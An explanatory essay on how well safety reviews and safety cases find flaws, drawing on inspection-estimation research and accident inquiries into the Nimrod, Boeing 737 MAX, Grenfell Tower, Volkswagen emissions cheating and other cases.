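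Reviewers' findings will also overlap too much if they discuss the case before comparing lists. Dividing the work has the opposite effect, because people who read different parts will share few findings even if they miss nothing. The outside reviewers of a safety case from Google DeepMind, an AI developer, took separate branches of the argument and then criticised each other's work. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but it makes the overlap a poor guide to how many remain. In 1995, Basili and colleagues' readers divided the work in a similar way. Those who reviewed the cash machine as designers, testers and users found 23 defects between them, but only 5 were found from all three points of view.

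Better formulas can allow for some of these differences. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four types of model, depending on whether some defects are easier to find than others and whether some people are better at finding them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) studied how such models could help inspectors decide when to stop. It recommends a model in which some defects are easier to find than others, together with a "jackknife" estimator. In its simplest form, this estimator adds the number of flaws found by k reviewers to (k−1)/k times the number that only one of them found. If four reviewers find 20 flaws, including 12 that were each found by only one reviewer, the estimated total is 20 + ¾ × 12 = 29.

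Even this formula assumes that at least one reviewer has some chance of finding each flaw. Estimates can also be too high. When researchers tried several estimators on requirements documents from a student project, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one from similar reviewers is weak evidence that the safety case is sound.

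### Why reviewers miss flaws

Too much material is the best measured of the possible causes, though the measurements come from only 26 developers. The NASA documents in Basili and colleagues' pilot were 27 pages long, and readers complained that they were too long for one session. The researchers shortened them for the 1995 experiment, and the share of defects that a reader found rose from 14% to 47%. They had also moved the experiment from the developers' offices to a classroom, which had fewer interruptions. But readers of the general documents also moved to the classroom, and they improved only from 21% to 25%.

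That comparison makes the setting an unlikely explanation for most of the gain. It is not conclusive, because the 1995 readers were different people and, unlike the 1994 readers, had also trained on a sample NASA document. The 1994 readers did not run out of time. They had up to three hours per document, and only one person used more than two. They apparently stopped because they thought they had finished or did not want to continue. The amount of material can't fully explain the missed flaws either, since the BMJ reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors in a single paper.

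Reviewers very plausibly miss flaws because they know too little about the system, but researchers have measured this cause less. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on using AI to help with reviews, notes that most reviewers know much less about a system than its developers do. They may first have to extract the argument from the documents, which the paper calls "industrial archaeology". Sometimes the documents don't contain the information reviewers need. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that peer reviewers in epidemiology seldom have the data or code behind a study, so they cannot check the most important parts of the analysis.

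Basili and colleagues found little relationship between a reader's results and years of experience as a designer, tester or user. Some less experienced readers seemed to apply the new method better, while one experienced reader admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do." This is evidence against relying on seniority, but it is weak evidence on whether knowledge of a particular system helps.

The third possible cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. One example comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products. Between 2010 and 2016, the company prepared six safety cases that satisfied its auditors. For the next certification, in 2018, its engineers had to argue that the system was unsafe and then try to eliminate each doubt. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports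 that this exposed more than twenty problems that everyone had previously missed.

One problem concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submit a change to the code. Earlier reviewers had asked whether programmers followed the rule, and a sample of records suggested that they did. When somebody asked whether anyone could think of a time they hadn't, some programmers said that people did not always repeat the check after revising a change. They had been worried about this for some time but had never had a good opportunity to mention it.

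Hobbs worked for the company and had no control group, and any further search might have found some of the same problems. The example also supports the explanation about knowledge, because the programmers knew about the missing checks and the auditors did not. The new question helped partly by getting that information from the programmers to the auditors.

Experiments on confirmation bias have not measured how many flaws it causes safety reviewers to miss. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Hobbs tested whether the notation engineers use affects the arguments they write, and regards the result as some evidence that a popular type of diagram encourages the bias. The test involved people writing safety arguments, not reviewing them. In *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm surveyed 60 software practitioners, 70% of whom said that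 biases and prior beliefs affected their own judgement in testing. The researchers also saw confirmation bias among 12 people trying to work out the hidden rule of a dice game, a task quite different from reviewing a safety case.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) is a closer comparison. In this experiment, people checked an AI system's answers by researching them online, and became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong.

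Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, doubted that confirmation bias had much to do with safety cases. Ladkin wrote that such a link would be worrying if real, but that a belief experience keeps confirming may simply be a successful generalisation. This is a fair objection to calling every optimistic assessor biased, but it is weaker against the QNX example, where the optimistic answer was wrong and a different question revealed the error.

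### Do safety cases make systems safer?

British regulators require safety cases in industries such as defence, nuclear power and rail. Yet Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found very little serious research into whether they improve safety. Practitioners often speak well of safety cases in interviews, but they are reporting their own experience. Habli and colleagues regard accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully as little more than detailed anecdotes.

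They argue that researchers should compare safety cases with other ways of spending the same money, such as following a detailed technical standard. They do not conclude that safety cases are useless. Researchers also need to explain how a safety case is supposed to change what engineers do, and in what circumstances, so that they can check each step. Without such an explanation, researchers would find it hard to learn much from a few accidents or from a lack of accidents.

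Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software. Some teams would write a full safety case, while others would keep a detailed list of hazards or produce the documents required by the industry's software standard. The researchers would use interviews and observation to compare how well the engineers understood the hazards, then count safety incidents caused by the software over five years. A more rigorous argument might make little difference for a familiar braking system but much more for an aircraft that taxis by itself.

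Such a study would be expensive. Companies rarely share their safety cases, and senior managers are unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice. Habli and colleagues think observing individual projects is more practical, though controlled experiments would be better.

Observation might also show that much of a safety case's benefit comes before anyone reviews it. Writing the case may force engineers to understand their system better, and Habli and colleagues raise the possibility that a safety case works only when its authors expect a rigorous review. If so, a demanding reviewer who finds few flaws may still have made the system safer, because the authors expected the review and corrected some flaws before submitting the case.

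## How have systems certified as safe turned out to be dangerous?

Official inquiries have found that some people, unlike the readers in those experiments, signed approvals without reading the documents. They have also found approvals based on documents that left out what the reviewer most needed to know.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Six minutes after the first fire warning, another pilot saw it explode. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel, which had most likely overflowed during refuelling, had reached a very hot air duct in the lower fuselage.

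The danger came from the combination of three changes made over about 20 years. Engineers fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning pack that drew on it in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. According to *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, there is at least an even chance that no part of XV230 failed. An inspector could have checked the duct and the fuel system against their designs and found both in order.

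The Nimrod had a safety case, which should have caught this kind of hazard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared most of it, and a Ministry of Defence project team finished it. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, as Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance*. Several of the safety case's statements about the fire hazard were false.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
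|---|---|
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in this area | The area had no such system |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout flights |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, there was about one leak a fortnight across the operational aircraft |

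Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could probably have corrected the second row, but few people at the aircraft's home base knew that the safety case existed, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). People could access the full safety case from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed XV230 was in both groups. The Review found that when the company handed over the work, it deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team had not read them carefully. Haddon-Cave says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

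The project team then had to judge the remaining hazards itself, and it classed the fire risk as "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that the team had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

A reviewer who signs without reading will approve a dangerous aircraft as readily as a safe one, so the signature is no evidence that the aircraft is safe. BAE Systems' concealment only partly excuses the reviewers, because they could have found the hazards that had not been fully assessed by reading the reports.

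Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weak evidence even before the fire, because the permanent refuelling equipment had been fitted for only about half that time and the RAF had been using the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, the air-conditioning duct on another Nimrod ruptured.

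The ministry was also under pressure to save money, and its logistics organisation aimed to cut costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave's *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) quotes a former senior officer who said that getting ahead had once depended on airworthiness, but that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget".

### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

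The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed all 346 people on the two planes.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines and mounted them differently, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

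Boeing assumed in its safety argument that pilots would recognise such a malfunction and correct it quickly. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to.

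The FAA delegates much of its checking to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, examine designs on the agency's behalf. Four of them knew about the ten-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems that later combined in the crashes. Boeing did not change the design enough, and the FAA did not hear of the concerns.

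In 2013, Boeing staff decided at a meeting not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function", because doing so could increase costs and require more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed.

Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful. It increased how far the system could move the horizontal part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, and also allowed it to act at low speeds. Insurance Journal (2020), reporting on an investigation by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, shows that news of these changes spread unevenly within the FAA.

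| People at the FAA | What they knew about the revised MCAS |
|---|---|
| Certification engineers | Boeing did not point out the changes to them |
| Flight-test staff | They knew that its range had increased |
| The official who let Boeing remove MCAS from pilot manuals | Said that nobody had mentioned the changes |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, also found that information about MCAS was scattered across the certification documents and that nobody had evaluated it as a complete function. The panel thought FAA specialists would probably have looked harder at MCAS if they had known the details.

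In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so a reviewer who checked only whether they had completed the required steps would have found little wrong. But the office also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The same year, US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

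Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is often harsher than the inspector general's. But the inspector general also concluded that the delegation system does not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who answered had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The true shares are uncertain because people who felt pressured may have been more likely to answer, or more afraid to.

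Boeing's defenders have some basis for blaming the airlines. A Lion Air mechanic, for example, supplied photographs of a sensor repair that turned out to show a different aircraft. Poor maintenance could explain why a sensor failed, but certification should have established what would happen when one did.

After the first crash, an FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash. The FAA (2022) listed seven safety issues, including the single sensor, the repeated commands and the assumptions about how pilots would respond.

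Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced even the simulator tests of pilot reaction times that the FAA ran while deciding whether to recertify the aircraft.

### Grenfell Tower and its fire tests

Boeing's reviewers lacked information about the real design. At Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, manufacturers supplied misleading information. On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, contractors had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The foam insulation behind the panels was also combustible.

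The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) blamed "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the tower's cladding panels and insulation. Arconic, which made the panels, sold them to be either riveted flat to the wall or folded into hanging trays called cassettes, which the contractors at Grenfell used. The company had test results from 2005 onwards showing that cassettes were much more dangerous in a fire than riveted panels.

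Arconic did not share those results with the British Board of Agrément, a private body that certifies construction products. In 2008, the board issued a certificate giving the panels a favourable fire rating, with no warning about cassettes. Arconic has denied that it sold an unsafe product or misled any certification body.

Celotex made most of the insulation and wanted to sell it for tall buildings. One way to do so was to pass a test in which engineers build a large section of wall, light a fire at its base and measure how the heat spreads. A wall containing the insulation failed in early 2014. That May, another wall passed with fire-resistant boards in critical positions, but Celotex did not mention the boards in its marketing. The inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, had been complicit.

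Even an honest pass would have been poor evidence that the wall at Grenfell was safe, because the test result applies only to the exact combination of materials in the tested wall. Celotex's test used cement outer panels, while Grenfell's were aluminium and polyethylene. A designer who saw that the insulation had "passed" needed to check what other materials were in the tested wall.

Manufacturers paid the British Board of Agrément for its certificates, which gave it a reason not to press them too hard. The inquiry found that it had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and examining their products rigorously. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, was supposed to check that certifiers were competent, but according to the inquiry it relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed. UKAS was partly trusting the certifier, which was partly trusting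 a manufacturer that had something to hide.

The local council's building inspectors were the last people who could have stopped the project. They did not properly scrutinise the choice of materials, though they could at least have asked whether anyone had tested this particular wall. The council certified the finished work in 2016.

Officials had seen strong evidence of the danger long before the Grenfell fire. In a government test in 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently, but the department responsible did not publish the results. When the government tested this type of panel again after the fire, walls built with it failed quickly, even with non-combustible mineral wool insulation. A check that would have revealed the problem had therefore been available for at least 16 years.

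### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen claimed that its diesel cars met American limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. To check such a claim, a laboratory runs a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds and measures the exhaust. Regulators had a real car, suitable instruments and a test that measured the right pollutants.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

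More laboratory tests would not have helped, because a car with the software would pass a thousand in a row, just as a clean car would. The 3/r rule from the section on testing assumes that tests resemble real use, but the software made these tests unrepresentative.

Two Volkswagen diesel cars that had passed emissions tests in a laboratory belonging to California's air regulator far exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had hired researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. In 2014, the researchers reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

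The council had expected the road tests to show that the cars were clean, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. When the tests showed otherwise, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall, but the Californian regulator kept testing and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted to cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

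About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Nobody can identify a particular person killed by their exhaust, but Barrett and colleagues (2015) estimated that the excess pollution from cars sold in the United States up to 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths there. If the road measurements had not been made, no crash or fire would have prompted an inquiry.

### When audits fail

Organisations usually audit a system after approving it, which gives them another chance to notice a mistake. *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examines how official reports on major accidents explain why earlier audits failed. It treats these explanations as counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something had been different. An investigator who criticises an audit for missing a hazard usually implies that a better audit would have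 found it and that somebody would then have dealt with it.

British inquiries have often criticized safety audits for examining process and neglecting substance. Haddon-Cave found this tendency in audits of military safety cases. Lord Cullen, a judge, had earlier heard similar evidence in an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which killed 31 people in 1999. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground. They checked whether a company was following its safety case, but seldom whether the safety case was adequate.

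Such an audit can be accurate and still miss the danger. An auditor could have correctly reported that the Nimrod had a safety case, a hazard log and an independent adviser.

Even when an inspection finds a danger, the authorities may not act on it. Pennington, who led a public inquiry into an outbreak of E. coli food poisoning in South Wales in 2005, describes the abattoir that supplied the contaminated meat. An independent inspector visited it in 1994 and gave its hygiene 11 points out of 100, the lowest score ever recorded in Britain. Despite a recommendation to close it, the abattoir stayed open. The same inspector returned in April 2005 and found very similar problems. The outbreak began that September, made 157 people ill and killed one of them. More penetrating inspections of the abattoir would have achieved little, because the authorities already had the information and did not act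 on it.

The butcher who sold the meat is a better example of a failure to detect false safety claims. His written food safety plan contained false statements, including that meat cooled at a physically impossible speed. Health officers inspected his business and did not notice, although they could have checked the cooling claim with a thermometer and a clock.

### What accident cases cannot show

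Unread documents and reviewers with conflicts of interest plausibly make accidents much more likely, but we can't establish this from accident reports alone, because nobody investigates the certificates that turned out to be sound.

Suppose officials certify 1,000 systems, 10 of them later have accidents, and investigators find that the reviewer had not read the file in 9 of those 10 cases. To tell whether unread files are linked to accidents, the investigators would also need to know how often reviewers skipped the file for the other 990 systems.

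| | Reviewers skip 900 files | Reviewers skip 100 files |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents among systems with unread files | 9 of 900, or 1% | 9 of 100, or 9% |
| Accidents among systems with files that were read | 1 of 100, or 1% | 1 of 900, or 0.1% |

In the first column, reading the file makes no difference to how often systems have accidents. In the second, systems with unread files have accidents about 80 times as often as systems whose files were read. The investigators' reports would look the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to examine a random sample of certificates, including many for systems that never had an accident.

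Inquiries also judge with hindsight. Haddon-Cave wrote that the loss of XV230 would have been avoided if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. The people preparing it might well have found the hazard, but they would have had to pick it out from many others without knowing which one would kill people. Even after the accident, experts disagreed about where the fuel had come from. The RAF's Board of Inquiry considered an overflow and a leaking coupling equally likely, while Haddon-Cave favoured the overflow and rejected the coroner's conclusion.

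Hindsight is a weaker objection to other findings. Even before the fire, it was possible to know that QinetiQ should have read the reports before approving them and that 40% of the hazards were still open. Hindsight hardly affects the Volkswagen findings, because the researchers measured the emissions before anyone knew of a scandal.

These four cases are therefore good evidence that a certificate can be valid even when almost no checking has been done, and they show in detail how that happens. They provide no estimate of how common it is.

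### Did safety cases make oil platforms safer?

The best-known argument for safety cases is based on North Sea oil platforms. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992. No fire or explosion on a British offshore platform has killed nearly as many people since.

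This is encouraging, but disasters of that size were rare anyway. Suppose that without the reforms one would have happened every 25 years on average. The chance of none in the 34 years since 1992 would then be e^(−34/25), or about 26%. If the reforms made such disasters ten times rarer, the chance would be about 87%. The clean record is about 3.4 times as probable if the reforms worked that well as if they did nothing, which is useful evidence but far from conclusive.

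The evidence also reflects all of Britain's offshore safety reforms together, not just safety cases. Operators had to install emergency valves that could cut off the flow of oil and gas from pipelines. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Either change could have prevented disasters even without safety cases.

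Smaller accidents provide more data. Leaks of oil and gas are a good warning sign because they can lead to explosions, and companies have reported fewer of them since the 1990s. But production has also fallen, and the industry has run separate campaigns to reduce leaks, which could also explain the decline. Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations, all of which were required to have safety cases, and found widespread problems with the maintenance of safety-critical equipment.

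The railways had safety cases before Ladbroke Grove too. Habli and colleagues' complaint about the lack of serious research, described in the previous section, therefore applies even to the industry that seems to offer the best evidence for safety cases. Haddon-Cave had studied a terrible example closely, yet in 2017 he still called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended reforming them instead of abolishing them. His opinion is informed, but he had not compared industries that use safety cases with similar ones that do not.

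## Why can safety procedures raise confidence without finding problems?

Deceit explains some of the failures in the last section, but the people who prepared the Nimrod safety case believed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and years of work did not change their minds. Researchers in engineering, sociology, accounting and law have offered several explanations for this, some much better supported by evidence than others.

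### Checks that could not change anyone's mind

Probative blindness occurs when a safety activity gives people more confidence than its findings justify. Rae and Alexander break this definition into three elements: somebody carries out a specific safety activity, people intend or believe that it will provide new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs about safety stay the same. The relevant beliefs are those of decision-makers, who may never meet the analysts. A safety poster doesn't qualify because nobody expects to learn from it, and a test that nobody ran doesn't qualify because no activity took place.

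To find examples, Rae and Alexander studied official reports on four cases: two battery failures on Boeing 787s in 2013, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion in 2010, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and four deaths in an Australian home insulation programme in 2009 and 2010. They listed the safety activities in each case and excluded any that did not take place, had no link to the accident, were never meant to reveal danger, or changed people's beliefs without leading to an effective response. This left sixteen activities.

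Some safety procedures cannot detect the problems they are meant to find. GS Yuasa, which made the 787's batteries, scanned every one for manufacturing defects and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too coarse to show the defects, so a batch full of them would also have passed.

On Deepwater Horizon, a safety test detected a leak, but the crew explained the result away. To check the cement that sealed the well, they lowered the pressure in the drill pipe and watched whether it rose again, which would mean the seal was leaking. It rose repeatedly. The crew decided that surrounding fluid must be squeezing the pipe, tried a different pipe, got a low reading and declared the test a success. The well blew out and 11 people died.

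A safety test works only if it reveals the danger and people believe the result. If a test reveals a bad seal 90% of the time, but the crew believes a bad result only 10% of the time, they will recognise only 9% of bad seals. The other 91% will pass, so bad seals will pass almost as often as good ones.

Rae and Alexander suggest that seven conditions lead to probative blindness. The examples below include the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing, and the Australian deaths, two of which were electrocutions involving metal staples and foil insulation.

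| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| People already believe the system is safe | GS Yuasa had over 14,000 similar cells in service, and none had overheated uncontrollably |
| Compliance replaces safety as the aim | Following a generic decision tree, staff on Deepwater Horizon sent away a team that could have checked the cement another way |
| Success means finding no problems | Before an earlier shuttle flight, NASA staff put the chance of losing foam from one area at 1%, counting missing records as flights without a loss; a later review put it at 10% |
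| Managers want certainty | Officials told an Australian minister about a "comprehensive risk assessment", though neither they nor their consultants claimed to be experts in the risks |
| Analysts lack skills or information | The engineer who modelled the damage to Columbia had used the program only twice before |
| Analysts are cut off from the work | The Australian officials consulted insulation installers but no electricians |
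| Problems would be hard to fix | The same officials treated the programme's start date as fixed |

Rae and Alexander offer these causes as "cautious hypotheses". They chose accidents in which beliefs about safety were already a prominent part of the story, and they had no comparison group. They also think the seven conditions are common in organisations that work with dangerous systems, so many projects that never had an accident presumably met them too.

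### A sound test with no surprises

The third element of the definition is a problem when a good test confirms a true belief. Suppose GS Yuasa fixes its scanner, scans a batch of good batteries and finds nothing wrong. Everyone already thought the batteries were good, so nobody changes their mind. All three elements are present, but the confidence is well founded, and the scan does not fit the main definition.

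Rae and Alexander write that an activity meant to provide information about safety fails if it leaves beliefs unchanged. But they also describe the failure as an "inability" to change beliefs, which is a better test. If the batteries had been bad, the company would have shipped them after using the old scanner, but the repaired scanner would have shown the problem and the company would have rejected them.

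This ambiguity matters little in the four accident cases, because the danger was real and a check that changed nothing had missed it. It matters more for the research Rae and Alexander propose next, which would use unchanged beliefs to identify probative blindness in everyday work. A company that made excellent products and tested them well would appear blind by this measure. Researchers would also need to know whether its checks catch real faults, which they could perhaps test by planting one.

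The definition fits the Australian case poorly for the opposite reason: officials' beliefs did change, but for the worse. They began with some awareness that untrained installers might get hurt, yet after several risk workshops, the final risk register left out training and workplace safety. Rae and Alexander jokingly call this "retrograde probative amnesia".

### Keeping the form and leaving the work alone

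An organisation can benefit from a procedure that finds nothing. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because outsiders expect them to. Having these makes it easier for an organisation to attract loans, donations and public support, whether or not they help it do its work.

But the expected rules are general and often suit the actual work badly. Enforcing them strictly would disrupt the work, and inspecting it closely would put the mismatch on record. Many organisations therefore keep the official structure, let staff work however seems practical, and avoid looking closely at the difference. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Their examples include schools that play down measures of achievement and hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates. A good example from safety is the Nimrod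 safety case, which few people at the aircraft's home base had heard of.

Safety procedures can raise confidence without finding problems even when nobody involved is cynical. Staff assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and outside bodies such as accrediting agencies accept credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan expect more decoupling, in which formal procedures are separated from actual work, where results are hard to judge. For example, it is much harder to tell whether a school has educated someone than to inspect a car. By that reasoning, claims about very rare failures should be especially prone to decoupling, since testers cannot observe a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

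The 1977 article presents hypotheses and proposes experiments, such as testing whether banks lend more to firms whose plans come with economic projections, but it contains no data.

Auditors often face a similar problem. They cannot inspect everything they are supposed to vouch for, so they inspect the organisation's own system for controlling it. In a hospital, for example, they might check that staff record and review mistakes without judging any of the treatment. Such an audit may describe the control system accurately but provide very little information about the patients. The accounting scholar Michael Power made this indirect checking a central theme of a book on the "audit explosion", the rapid spread of formal checking.

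The Australian insulation programme shows how little an audit can reveal about a hazard. Until October 2009, inspectors visited fewer than 1% of the installations, and auditors mostly examined paperwork for signs of fraud, so they could find nothing wrong with the invoice for a lethal installation. The example supports only part of Power's argument, because inspectors could have looked inside more roofs if the government had paid them to.

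In *The audit society*, Power (2000) acknowledged that many of the theory's claims needed more empirical support and that researchers had not yet shown that the audit explosion extended beyond Britain.

### Plans written to reassure

In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, a company that ran the Alaskan pipeline for seven oil companies, had a 248-page plan for such spills, and regulators had approved it. In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, the sociologist Lee Clarke compared the plan with what happened.

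At the state's insistence, Alyeska had included a scenario for a spill of 8.4 million gallons. It assumed low waves, good visibility, flawless communication and a wind of 5 knots, although Alyeska had assumed a stronger wind of 8 knots for a spill one-fiftieth of the size. The scenario predicted that crews would recover half of the oil at sea and that only 5% would remain in the environment. During the actual spill, the barge that was supposed to carry floating barriers to the ship had been unloaded, which caused a 10-hour delay. By the third day, winds had reached 70 miles per hour. An effective response would have needed nearly 500,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, but only 4,000 gallons were on hand.

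Clarke doesn't think greed alone explains the plan, since the state's environmental regulator had accepted it too. Such plans, which Clarke calls "fantasy documents", reassure everyone that somebody is in control. In an account published by the University of Chicago Press, Clarke recalls thinking of the phrase after discovering that the town of Valdez had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

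Some people involved in the response thought the plan was basically sound and blamed organisations that were too slow to use the two days of calm seas. Clarke replies that no amount of floating barrier could have contained so much oil. The lack of dispersant is even stronger evidence against the plan, and it doesn't depend on hindsight, because anyone could have checked the supply before the accident.

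Clarke's *Mission Improbable* extends the argument to plans for nuclear meltdowns and nuclear war. According to Grist (2010), Clarke describes most corporate contingency plans as fantasy documents. A few striking cases cannot show that this is true of most plans, and Clarke's report on Alaska praises the detailed planning and simulator training in nuclear power and aviation.

### Accepting the form as proof

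Judges can also come to treat a procedure as proof that it works. American law forbids employers to discriminate, but the main statutes do not tell them which procedures to adopt. Many employers introduced grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, which their lawyers told them would help protect them in court. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated. They did so most often when the employee had little clout, or when they had to rule on something they could not observe, such as the employer's motives.

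Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to study who won. In one case, an employee named Leopold sued the company Baccarat, saying that her immediate supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told her to report harassment to that same supervisor. The judge acknowledged this flaw but still ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

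For every 100 opinions, judges accepted about 40 policies or other structures without real scrutiny. They scrutinised about 42 others and found 20 of those inadequate. If the unexamined ones were inadequate at a similar rate, having one was poor evidence of fair treatment, though judges may have looked harder at the ones that seemed suspicious.

Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred in this way, even after Krieger and colleagues controlled for the type of case and the judge's politics. Deference may not have decided these cases, since a judge who has already concluded that an employee's case is weak may cite the company's policy to justify the ruling. But the link was stronger for liberal judges, so sympathy for employers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

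The research is about courts and discrimination. Safety regulators also have to judge things they cannot observe and may respond in the same way, but this is an extrapolation from the research.

### What safety staff do all day

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish what safety staff do ("safety work") from whether workers get hurt ("the safety of work"). They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, which may prevent injuries but also has other purposes. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post that criticises the theory, lists the theory's four kinds of safety work: affirming that the organisation values safety, proving safety to outsiders, setting and following rules, and changing the physical workplace.

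Only the last of these directly removes a hazard. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed that safety professionals concentrated on the other three. These professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks, and they struggled to get physical changes made because line managers' objectives took priority over the professionals' advice.

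This is direct evidence about ordinary work, so it usefully complements the accident studies. But an ethnography cannot measure how many injuries the paperwork prevented. A rule that keeps people away from a machine may prevent more injuries than a new guard, even if the person who maintains the rulebook struggles to explain the rule's purpose.

The theory also raises the awkward question of what evidence inspectors rely on when they try to protect frontline workers by regulating management systems. Rae and Provan asked this in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a 2020 Comcare session for Australian inspectors.

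### How the mechanisms feed one another

The 787 batteries show how confidence can grow as a claim passes from one organisation to the next. GS Yuasa drove a nail through a battery cell and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. It documented only one such test, which used a development unit and was run below the battery's maximum operating temperature. Thales, which designed the electrical subsystem, used GS Yuasa's figures in its analysis, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the FAA reviewed Boeing's. Each organisation appeared to endorse the conclusion, but they all relied on the same nail test.

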